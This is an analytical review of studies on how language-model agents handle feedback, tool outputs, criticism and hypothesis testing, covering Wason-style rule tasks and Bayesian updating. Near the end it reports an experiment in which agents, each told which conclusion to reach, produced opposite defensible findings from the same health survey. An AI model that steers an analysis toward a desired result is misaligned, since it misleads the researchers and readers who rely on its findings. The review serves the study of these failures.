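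A model can also write that it accepts a correction and then repeat its answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and, for some benchmarks, a full worked solution. GPT-4.1 mini explained what was wrong without revealing the answer, and the model being tested then tried again, for up to ten rounds. The tested models included three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.7 with and without extended reasoning.

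Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers compared it with the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback. On problems from the AIME maths competition, even the best models stayed 15–25% below this target. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they stayed 3–8% below.

Another model, o4-mini, classified the questions that Claude 3.7 still got wrong on four of the benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark and the reasoning setting, it attributed 63–100% of them to a failure to use clear feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its classifications.

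When Jiang and colleagues asked the models whether they understood the feedback and would update their view, the models said yes more than 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a knowing-doing gap than the judgments in the search experiment, because a model can say yes without having worked out what to change.

Models resisted correction more when they were more confident in their answers. To measure confidence, the researchers sampled 50 answers and calculated their semantic entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they diverge. Models corrected almost none of their errors when the entropy was lowest and 40–80% when it was higher. Resistance was not consistently greater on well-known topics or on problems with more reasoning steps, and it did not occur on the same questions for every model.

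This finding is partly circular because the 50 answers came after the model had read the feedback. A model that still gives the same wrong answer 50 times has already resisted the correction. The result shows that the model resists consistently, but not that confidence caused the resistance.

Some of the resistance may also have been justified. In one published example, Llama 4 Scout answers that wheat began the Green Revolution. The model then receives feedback to reconsider which cereal came first, with no new facts, and keeps its answer. Histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Norman Borlaug's wheat programme in Mexico, so the answer key may be wrong. The prompt also didn't mention that the feedback came from a source with the right answer, which would have been a good reason to trust it.

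To force models to try something new, the researchers sampled 25 answers at a time and discarded any that the model had already given. Accuracy rose but still fell short of the targets.

Feedback can still help. In the same study, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared models' corrections to answers with and without feedback. They planted errors in answers written by OpenAI's o3, for example by reversing a condition in code, and asked other models to improve the answers. They also tested real user complaints.

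| Percent of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26 | 53 |

With planted errors, feedback eliminated about two thirds of the failures Gemini 3 Flash would otherwise have left. The figures for real complaints are less certain, because the model that graded those repairs often disagreed with human annotators. The planted errors were also in another model's text, and models tend to correct another model's mistakes more readily than their own. In *Feedback Friction*, each model had to give up its own answer. Qwen3-8B did not have that disadvantage with the planted errors, but it still left more than a fifth of them unfixed.

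## The view that agents give way too easily

Outside feedback can also lead a model to give up a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that tools have this effect even when they work correctly. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks how many ways you can choose 82 things from 85. The answer is 98,770, which is also the number of ways to choose 3 from 85, and the correct option accepts both expressions. The model gave this option a probability of 99%, then ran a short Python program that confirmed the two expressions are equal. But it decided that a single number was a more direct answer, switched to the option with only the number, and was again 99% sure.

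### How much weight a tool should get

Zhao and colleagues treat revision as a weighted average of the model's own belief and the belief that the tool's output supports. They measure both in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds on the correct answer:

revised log-odds = (1 − λ) × model's log-odds + λ × tool's log-odds

The weight λ runs from 0, where the model ignores the tool's output, to 1, where it relies only on that output. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 95%, and the tool's output supports 60%. With equal weights (λ = 0.5), the revised probability is 84%. A model that started at 30% would rise to 44% with the same output and weight.

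The researchers prove that λ should be zero whenever the model's log-odds are at least as high as the log-odds the tool can be expected to support. Any weight on the tool then does more harm than good on average. Below that threshold, giving the tool at least a little weight helps.

The result depends on averaging, in which any weight given to the tool is taken from the model. Bayes' rule multiplies odds instead. If the tool is an independent source that favours the correct answer by 1.5 to 1, it should raise the model's confidence in that answer from 95% to 97%, whereas averaging lowers it to 84%.

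An agent also can't apply the threshold directly, because computing the log-odds of the correct answer requires knowing which answer is correct. A model that assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer is far below the threshold but can't detect this. Zhao and colleagues instead ran each question once with tools and once without, and kept the answer from the run that ended with more decisive probabilities. This beat choosing between the two runs at random by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points.

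### How often tools spoil correct answers

The threshold predicts where tools should do damage. To test this, the researchers gave three open models a Python interpreter and a Wikipedia search, and recorded the probability of each option before and after every tool call. They estimated a tool's expected support by averaging the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer after the call in similar cases. A harmful flip is a call after which the model's answer changes from correct to wrong.

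| Harmful flips, percent of tool calls | Model's belief stronger than the tool's expected support | Tool's expected support at least as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.2 | 0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.5 | 0.1 |

Some of this contrast follows from the starting probabilities. When a model gives the correct answer a low probability, its own answer is often already wrong, so it can't change from right to wrong. Very high probabilities also have more room to fall than to rise. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues kept each starting probability and shuffled the changes among questions of similar difficulty. In the riskier group, the correct answer's probability fell from above 50% to below it in 15.3% of Qwen3-Coder's calls, compared with 10.2% in the shuffled data. Starting confidence and difficulty therefore don't explain about a third of these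 reversals.

Tools still helped Qwen3-Coder overall, raising the average probability of the correct answer by 17 points. Combining the groups gives a worse result for the other two models. Nemotron's calls changed a correct answer to a wrong one about 12% of the time and a wrong answer to a correct one about 2% of the time, compared with about 13% and 6% for Qwen3.5-9B. This is some of the best evidence that giving way is the more common error, because most of the tool outputs were real rather than planted.

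The failed runs only partly fit the theory. GPT-5 labelled 5,725 runs that ended in a wrong answer. The tool evidence appeared to support the wrong answer in 37% of them and to contradict it in 34%. In nearly all the runs where it appeared to contradict the answer, the agent was still at least 80% sure. Too much trust in the tool can't explain these mistakes, because the agents held on to a wrong answer against the evidence, as in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues.

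### One clue with four introductions

To separate the effect of misleading evidence from the effect of its authority, Zhao and colleagues kept a misleading clue fixed and changed how they introduced it. They chose questions on which Qwen3-Coder had been confident and right before a tool call but wrong afterwards. Annotators rewrote the misleading idea behind each switch as a short claim. The researchers then presented the same claim to each model in four ways, with no tools running, and counted how often the model abandoned an answer it got right without the claim.

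| Percent of correct answers abandoned | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An external tool now reports" the claim | 77.0 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| The claim as reference information | 63.7 | 26.8 | 41.9 |
| The claim as something the model may have overlooked | 78.6 | 44.1 | 85.0 |
| The tool report with a warning that tools can be wrong | 37.4 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

The claim's wording never changed, so the differences must come from the introductions. But the introductions had little effect without the claim. Qwen3-Coder abandoned at most 10% of its answers when it received only an introduction.

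Qwen3.5-9B followed the claim half as often when it came from a tool as when it came as reference information, so the results don't show that models defer to tools in particular. Suggesting that the model had overlooked something had the largest effect on average. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that asking a model to look for problems can lead it to abandon a correct answer.

The percentages also overstate how easily models give way in ordinary use, because the researchers selected claims that had already misled Qwen3-Coder. Every claim was false, so the experiment didn't test whether the warning also made models reject true claims, which would make the warning less useful.

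### False search results and false sums

Yang and colleagues, who found agents repeating tool results they had questioned in their reasoning, also measured how often models gave up correct answers for false results. They first asked 14 models factual questions without a tool. Then they let the models search the web and rewrote the results to contain a plausible wrong answer. On average, models adopted the false answer on 56% of the questions they had answered correctly without the tool. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after a search. Stronger models gave way less often, but in a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted the false answer on 33–40% of such questions.

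Agents may sometimes be right to give way. Each question had one fixed false answer, so searching again would tend to confirm it, and several web pages that agree are usually better evidence than a model's memory. Facts also change after a model's training ends, but models gave way more than half the time even on facts that never change.

Agents have less excuse for giving way on arithmetic. Yang and colleagues let models run code to evaluate expressions such as a single multiplication or logarithm, then altered the output by 1% to 100%, sometimes reversing its sign. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 mini, could solve 85–94% of the problems without code, but on the problems they had solved, they adopted the false output about half the time. Across all 14 models, agents accepted 24.5% of results that were wrong by at least a factor of two.

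The researchers also gave six of the models the same false numbers in other ways. On problems they could solve, the models adopted the false numbers 39.4% of the time when the numbers came from code, but only 0.2% of the time when the user supplied them. The source wasn't the only difference, since only one setup involved running a tool. A model that has run code may treat the calculation as finished, while one that reads a number in a message may still do the calculation itself. With search results, by contrast, models gave way slightly more often to the user than to the tool.

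### When a wrong tool overrides what an agent can see

Agents that answer questions about images face a similar choice between a tool's report and their own reading of the picture. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that could call tools to read text, detect objects and estimate depth. They asked it for its best answer just before and after each of 15,782 calls. The answer changed from wrong to right in 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong in 9.9%. The other calls didn't change whether the answer was right.

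In a sample where another model could check the tool's output against the image, the agent abandoned a correct prediction after a wrong output in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%) and kept it in the rest. These figures are rough, because two rounds of annotation differed on whether the output was checkable or correct for 35% of the sample.

The 13.9% should also be compared with the rate for calls in general. The 9.9% includes calls made when the prediction was already wrong, so the rate among correct predictions must be higher. It would also be 13.9% if the agent was right before 71% of its calls. It is hard to say how much of the damage came from the tool being wrong without knowing how often the agent was right beforehand.

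A controlled test by Liu and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They showed the agent photographs containing a certain object and added a made-up detector report. When the report confirmed the object, the agent gave a 99% probability that it was visible. When the report denied it, the probability fell to 14%, or to 46% if the prompt told the agent to distrust tools that contradicted the image. Under Bayes' rule, a fall from 99% to 14% is justified only if the report is about 600 times as likely when the object is absent as when it is present, and few detectors are that reliable. The agent may have been less than 99% confident without any report, but its confidence would have to be much lower to justify the drop.

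### Bad feedback compared with none

An agent that gives way to false results might do better with no results at all. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested this by keeping the agent, prompt and available actions the same and changing only whether the tool returned true results, no evidence, or misleading evidence. The misleading evidence was text from the wrong pages for the search tasks and a calculator result shifted by about 10% for the maths problems.

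| Score | True results | No evidence | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking factual claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, and the other scores are percentages correct. In every row, scores were lower with misleading results than with none. Comparing only true and false results wouldn't have shown this, because a lower score with false results could mean either that the tool had stopped helping or that it was doing harm.

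Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm to excessive trust, but part of it seems to come from persistence. When given text from the wrong pages, GPT-4o used 7.81 of its eight steps on average. It could often have answered from memory, but it probably kept searching until it ran out of steps, as agents did in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. The calculator is a better example of misplaced trust, because a result that is 10% off looks usable and the agent has no reason to keep looking.

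The harm mostly disappeared when only the first search went wrong. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 44.8 when every search returned true results. So one false result rarely determined the agent's final answer, which is consistent with the high recovery rates in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*. But the model scored only 9.5 when every search returned pages on related topics that lacked the answer.

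Qwen2.5-7B failed more often in runs where it hedged more after its first search. Poor search results may have caused both the hedging and the failures, but the agent could evidently express uncertainty without finding a better way to answer.

### Stubborn and pliable in one model

These findings seem to contradict the evidence that models keep wrong answers despite good feedback. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports both tendencies in the same model. The main experiments used Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. It answered two-option questions about the latitude of cities, and the researchers measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the options. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, agreed or disagreed, or they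 withheld that model's answer. They had invented the other model so that they could set its answer and accuracy freely.

Some runs also showed the model its own first answer, while others replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. With the first answer visible and no advice, the model never changed its answer.

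This attachment was specific to its own answers. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden. On an easy task, it changed its answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when they left its correct answer in place, so it was not just copying what it saw. *Self-Correction Bench* found a related effect, in which models missed errors in their own text that they corrected in a user's.

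Gemma also gave opposing advice far too much weight. With two options, a Bayesian should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than its own first answer. The table shows what Gemma did when it couldn't see its first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which a Bayesian switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
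| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually changed its answer when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, unless it was at least 77% confident, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin toss on these questions. Under Bayes' rule, if Gemma is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall only to 63%, and it should keep its answer. Overall, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. Supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far, so the model was not simply deferring to all advice.

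The two biases pull in opposite directions, as the gap between the model's final confidence and the Bayesian figure shows:

| Final confidence compared with Bayes' rule, percentage points | Own answer hidden | Own answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | +21 |
| Supporting advice | +5 | +9 |
| Opposing advice | −30 | +9 |

When the model could see its answer and received opposing advice, its attachment to that answer and its excessive response to criticism nearly cancelled out, leaving it slightly overconfident. An agent is usually in a similar position, since its own conclusion is in the conversation when a contrary result arrives. A small change could then make it hold on too firmly or give way too easily. If the harness removes the agent's earlier conclusion to save space, or a new session reviews the work as someone else's, the attachment may disappear and leave only the excessive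 response to criticism.

Kumaran and colleagues also found the attachment in GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the excessive response to criticism in GPT-4o. A separate study of up to 19 models, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), reports that they can favour their earlier choices when judging options. But an adviser with a stated accuracy is simpler than a tool output, whose reliability an agent usually has to estimate, so the size of each bias could be quite different in a working agent.

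### Whether an agent's next change of mind is predictable

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for both biases without telling them anything false. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best candidate in seven collections of real results, such as results from chemical reactions with different ligands, solvents and temperatures. In each of ten rounds, each model chose a small batch of experiments and then saw the results.

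The researchers estimated the models' beliefs in two ways. To measure stated beliefs, they had GPT-5-mini read each model's reasoning and assign every ligand, solvent and so on a probability of belonging to the best candidate. They inferred acted-on beliefs from the experiments each model chose. The two agreed fairly well (correlation 0.76), so the models mostly acted on what they wrote.

To judge the updates without knowing the ideal strategy, Akke and colleagues used a property of rational belief called the martingale property. A rational agent can expect to change its mind, but it can't predict in which direction. If it expected the next results to raise its confidence in a ligand from 40% to 50%, it would already have reason to be at 50%. Its current belief should therefore tell an observer nothing about the average direction of its next change. The test fits a line to many such changes:

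change in belief = a + M × current belief

A rational agent has a slope M of zero. If there are four ligands and M is −0.2, ligands that the agent gives 65% lose 8 points on average after the next results, while those at 5% gain 4. The agent's strong beliefs are repeatedly too strong, which suggests that it overreacted to earlier results. A positive slope means entrenchment, with favoured options gaining further support whatever the results.

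A second test compares the total movement in an agent's beliefs with the drop in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a rational agent, the two totals match on average. If an agent goes from 50/50 between two ligands to 90/10, its movement is 0.32 and its uncertainty falls by 0.32. If it then swings back to 50/50, its total movement is 0.64, but its uncertainty has returned to where it started. Frequent swings like this are another sign of overreaction.

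Errors in measuring beliefs can make a rational agent fail both tests. If GPT-5-mini's reading of a belief is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, which looks like a swing in belief. In simulations of a rational agent with noisy readings, the uncorrected slope was −0.035. Akke and colleagues corrected it by using the reading from one round earlier, which doesn't share that error, and the slope was then close to zero.

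After this correction, the models still overreacted in every round. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds. Removing the chemical names, or disguising the whole task as a choice among cars, animals and trees, did not change the direction of the bias. The researchers conclude that these results rule out entrenchment. An earlier study using the slope test found entrenchment in models that reasoned repeatedly without new data, so the two findings may apply to different situations.

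Agents give way too easily on average, but they hold on to some beliefs. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand in one of the reaction datasets, with or without reasoning or statistical tools. GPT-5.4 also kept choosing one group of amino acids for the protein TrpB, although those amino acids did worse on average. An agent can overreact to the results it gets and still hold a fixed belief about an option it never tries.

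The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but their choices stayed closer to earlier candidates than those of almost any statistical method in the comparison. When Akke and colleagues hid the table of past results and let the models learn from the data only through a statistical tool, the models explored more widely and their choices better matched their stated intentions.

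## Whether agents look for evidence that could prove them wrong

An agent that avoids testing its beliefs seldom finds evidence against them, so how well it would handle such evidence matters little. For example, GPT-5.4 kept avoiding the best ligand, and many of the science agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied made claims they never tested.

### Wason's number task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, the psychologist Peter Wason (1960) studied whether people look for evidence that could prove them wrong. He told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each proposal, he told them whether the new set followed the rule. The rule was that the numbers increase.

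Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8-10-12. The answer is yes, and the participant becomes more confident. But the answer would also be yes if the rule were "even numbers" or "rising numbers", so it gives no reason to prefer the guess over them. Trying 20-22-24 and 100-102-104 wouldn't reveal the mistake either. Trying 1-2-3, which doesn't fit the guess, would also get a yes, which would refute the guess.

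*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how people trying to work out a rule chose their tests. Six people were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 were eventually right. Those six proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fitted it. For people whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

Psychologists came to use the term confirmation bias for people's preference for tests that fit their guess. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) objected that much of this behavior is better understood as a "positive test strategy", in which people test cases where they expect a yes. Whether this strategy is a mistake depends on how the guessed rule relates to the true rule. The table shows this by swapping the two rules.

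| True rule | Guess | Test | Fits the guess? | Answer | Refutes the guess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising numbers | Even numbers rising by two | 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rising numbers | Even numbers rising by two | 1-2-3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Even numbers rising by two | Rising numbers | 1-2-3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Even numbers rising by two | Rising numbers | 6-4-2 | No | No | No |

People can refute a guess that is narrower than the real rule only by testing cases that don't fit the guess, and a guess that is broader only by testing cases that do. In Wason's task, guesses tend to be too narrow because the example 2-4-6 suggests many rules more specific than the real one. According to *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, even in this task people can find the rule using rational strategies other than trying to disprove their guess.

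Coding agents' guesses are usually too broad. In the shop example, the agent claims that every discounted order now comes to the right total. Only a discounted order can refute that claim, so the agent can look for contrary evidence by testing only discounted orders, as long as it picks the ones most likely to go wrong, such as one placed through the checkout page.

### The same task for language models

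Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a version of Wason's task with 16 hidden rules. They tested eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, once with the reasoning ("thinking") mode on and once with it off. Each of the 80 test episodes starts with three numbers that fit four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, the numbers −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, have the largest in the middle, mix positive and negative, and include a multiple of 3. The model states a guess, proposes three numbers, is told whether they fit the hidden rule, and guesses again, for 45 turns. It is never told whether a guess was right, and an episode counts as a success if any guess was right.

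To measure the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests, another model turned each guess into a short program that checked whether the next proposed numbers fit the guess. One of the researchers checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

With ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all the models tended to choose fitting tests, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.72. Gemini reached 78% with the best of the special prompts described below. GPT-4o named the right rule in nine episodes, each time as its opening guess, before running any tests. In the other 71 episodes, it ran 45 tests and never found the rule.

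Across models and prompts, a higher ratio went with more success, as it had in people. But the comparison between the two modes of the Qwen3 models points the other way:

| | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

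Thinking made all three models more successful but less inclined to test against their guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the gain did not come from reduced bias. It may have come from better guessing. With 45 turns and no penalty for a wrong guess, a model that keeps proposing new, plausible rules has a good chance of finding the right one, even if it chooses its tests poorly.

### Two prompts borrowed from studies of people

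Psychologists have found ways to make people better at Wason's task, and the researchers turned two of them into prompts. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the example, propose numbers with the opposite feature, and test whether they fit the rule. Dual-Goal gives the model two rules to find, one for sets called DAX and one for sets called MED. MED means "not DAX", so the feedback carries the same information as yes or no, but the second goal gives the model a reason to look for sets that break the DAX rule.

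In the paper's illustration, the starting numbers are 12, −36 and −36, and the hidden rule is that all three are even. With ordinary instructions, the model guesses that the last two numbers must be equal, and tests 2-4-4 and then 4-6-6. With the Dual-Goal prompt, it makes the same guess but tests 2-4-6, learns that this also fits the hidden rule, and switches to the right rule.

The table averages the results over the models in each group.

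| | Ordinary prompt | Dual-Goal | Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, six thinking models | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Ratio, six thinking models | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Success, five non-thinking models | 19% | 13% | 25% |
| Ratio, five non-thinking models | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

According to the paper's abstract, the prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but those figures apply only to the thinking models. The other models performed worse with Dual-Goal.

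Even among thinking models, the gains don't follow the ratio closely. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success from 50% to 59% while the model's ratio stayed at about 0.37. Dual-Goal more than doubled the ratio, to 0.81, and raised success to 58%. The prompts also do more than change which tests a model picks, since Think-in-Opposites, for instance, explains what to conclude from each answer.

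The type of rule made a large difference. With Dual-Goal, the thinking models' average success on rules about sign, such as "all positive", rose from about 14% to 72%. On rules about number properties, such as "all primes" or "all cubes", it fell from about 65% to 57%. (The breakdown doesn't quite add up to the overall rates, so the smaller of these differences may mean little.)

Klayman and Ha's objection may explain some of this. One in eight of the possible sets in the researchers' number range is all positive, but only about one in 11,000 is all cubes. Suppose the starting numbers are −27, 8 and 27, the hidden rule is "all cubes", and the model guesses "exactly two odd numbers". Testing 3-4-5, which fits the guess, gets a no and refutes it, while testing 2-4-6, which doesn't fit, also gets a no but leaves the guess standing. Only the first test is useful, yet it counts as a sign of bias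 under the ratio, and the second counts as a sign of open-mindedness. Jhaveri and colleagues mention the objection but keep Wason's measure because their rules are "generally broad", which is fair for most of the rules but not for "all cubes".

A better measure would be how evenly a test divides the rules that are still possible. If 12 rules are equally likely and k of them would give a yes, the expected number left after the answer is

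rules left = (k² + (12 − k)²) / 12

That is 6 when k is 6, and about 10 when k is 1 or 11. The formula doesn't depend on whether the test fits the model's current guess. If every test could split the list as evenly as possible, four tests would be enough to narrow 12 rules to one.

In a small experiment much like this, the researchers gave the three Qwen3 models, in thinking mode, a list of 12 equally likely rules, five guesses and four tests.

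| | Ratio, ordinary prompt | Ratio, Think-in-Opposites | Success, ordinary prompt | Success, Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.92 | 69% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 1.91 | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 2.05 | 77% | 79% |

Five different guesses picked at random from the list would include the right rule 42% of the time, so the models were learning from their tests. But doubling the ratio barely helped the two larger models. Jhaveri and colleagues attribute this to the task being easy. It also fits the idea that the ratio matters only when a model's guesses are too narrow and it has no list of alternatives that includes broader ones.

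### Training models to test against their guesses

A prompt has to be written for each task, so the team also tried to make the habit permanent by fine-tuning. They had a model play 1,600 training episodes with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and kept all 72,000 test turns, including those from episodes it failed. Then they trained a model to produce the same responses from the ordinary prompt alone. The evaluation episodes used different rules from the training ones.

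To see whether the habit carried over, they used the Blicket test, which psychologists devised to study how children reason about causes. In the test, some of a group of four or eight objects can switch on a machine. The player puts objects on the machine, sees whether it lights up, and must work out which objects matter and whether the machine needs at least one of them, all of them or exactly one.

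| Success with the ordinary prompt | Number rules | Blicket test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 21% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own tests | 35% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Qwen3-32B's tests | 59% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 41% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on its own tests | 64% | 77% |

The training worked well on new number rules. Part of the small model's jump to 59% came from imitating a stronger model, since it reached 44% even when the stronger model had used the ordinary prompt. Only Qwen3-32B clearly improved on the Blicket test, where the small model's gains could be due to chance. Qwen3-32B scored even higher, at 86%, when the researchers left it untrained and put the instruction in its prompt.

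The researchers also tested the models on competition mathematics, telling them when an answer was wrong and allowing up to five more attempts. After training on its own tests, Qwen3-8B went from solving 33% of the AIME 2025 problems to 60%, and from 30% to 40% on a harder set. Qwen3-32B's gains were small and could be due to chance. Since Qwen3-8B had not clearly improved at the Blicket test, where Qwen3-32B had, it is hard to say that either model learned a general habit.

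The mathematics result also doesn't measure whether a model looks for evidence against its answer, because the model had just been told that the answer was wrong. The training seems to have made the model more likely to try a different approach, which is useful to an agent after a failed check but won't make it run the check.

### Whether it is the same bias that people have

Other studies test models for confirmation bias with questionnaires. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases. For confirmation bias, they presented a model with a proposal of its own and a set of arguments against it. In one version the model had not yet decided on the proposal, and in the other it already had. The model then chose, on an eleven-step scale from 0% to 100%, how many of the arguments were relevant. The score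 is

bias = (share relevant before deciding − share relevant after) / (larger of the two)

A model that calls 80% of the arguments relevant before the decision and 60% after it scores 0.25. The score measures whether a model discounts contrary arguments it is given, so it doesn't show whether the model would look for them itself. Discounting them may be reasonable, since an objection can matter less once a decision is final.

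GPT-4o averaged 0.00 on the questionnaire, so a past decision made no difference on average. On the number task, it ran about four tests that fit its guess for every one that contradicted it, and it never found the right rule through testing. Both results can hold because a model can weigh objections fairly and still be bad at finding them. A reader who saw only the questionnaire result would think the model had no problem.

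A questionnaire in *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) covers how a model chooses tests but still doesn't observe it choosing any. It uses another of Wason's puzzles, with four cards showing A, 4, K and 7 and the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over are A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. The model picks one of five descriptions of its approach instead of picking cards. These range from looking only for confirmation to looking only for exceptions. A model could describe a good approach and then turn over the wrong cards. The scale also treats the A card as the one most likely to confirm the rule, although, in line with Klayman and Ha's point, it can refute the rule just as well as the 7 can.

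*CoBRA*, which is meant for building simulated people with adjustable biases, defines a bias purely by behaviour and cautions that a model that behaves like a biased person need not have the same bias inside. That caution also applies to the number task. Models behave like people in that both favour tests that fit their current guess, and prompts designed for people help some models. But in people, "confirmation bias" often suggests someone protecting a belief, and it is less clear that the models had a stable belief to protect. The harness deleted a model's reasoning after each turn, leaving only the guesses, tests and answers. When the researchers had Qwen3-8B redo 100 of its guesses ten times each from the same point, the new guess matched the original 82% of the time.

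A simpler explanation is that models, like people, start with a rule and generate examples that fit it, so they don't try numbers outside the rule unless an instruction leads them to. If so, agents that fail to test their conclusions may be less stubborn than they seem, and suggesting an alternative to test could help more than telling them to be open-minded. These experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

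### Experiments designed to break a claim

Every test in the number task gives a clear answer, but in most sciences an agent can analyse a dataset in many defensible ways and stop when it likes the result. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that this makes agents that analyse data riskier than agents that write software. A coding agent's program has to run and pass tests, so each round rules out some wrong programs, unless the tests are based on the same misreading of the task. An agent can analyse a fixed dataset many times without ruling out any explanation, because only new measurements can separate explanations that fit the existing data equally well.

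In a demonstration of how easily agents produce opposite findings, two agents analyzed the same American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no link. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, and each produced the finding it was told to produce.

| | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
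|---|---|---|
| Agent told to find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Agent told to find none | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Fa and Culjak report the second agent's figures per 1 nmol/L, and the conflict looks smaller when both agents' results are on the same scale. The second interval includes −0.045, so the second analysis is too imprecise to contradict the first. The effect is also tiny on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Still, one agent would have reported a significant association and the other no evidence of one, and a reader who saw only one report couldn't tell that the agent had started with its conclusion. The agents did what their prompts demanded, so the demonstration doesn't show how often an agent with a neutral prompt would drift towards a publishable result.

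*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that released code and results don't show whether the experiment could have refuted the hypothesis. If an agent changes its method, its dataset and a setting all at once and credits the improvement to the method, anyone can rerun the code and get the same improvement, but that doesn't test whether the method caused it.

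Fa and Culjak propose that any claim an agent helps produce without an experiment should come with a serious attempt to refute it. The agent would list other explanations, such as a hidden common cause or a biased sample, and run the checks most likely to expose them. Journals would require an analysis package that reviewers could run, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Their best argument is that researchers used to skip such checks because they took time that could go into the next paper, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no time or effort can try to refute it just as easily.

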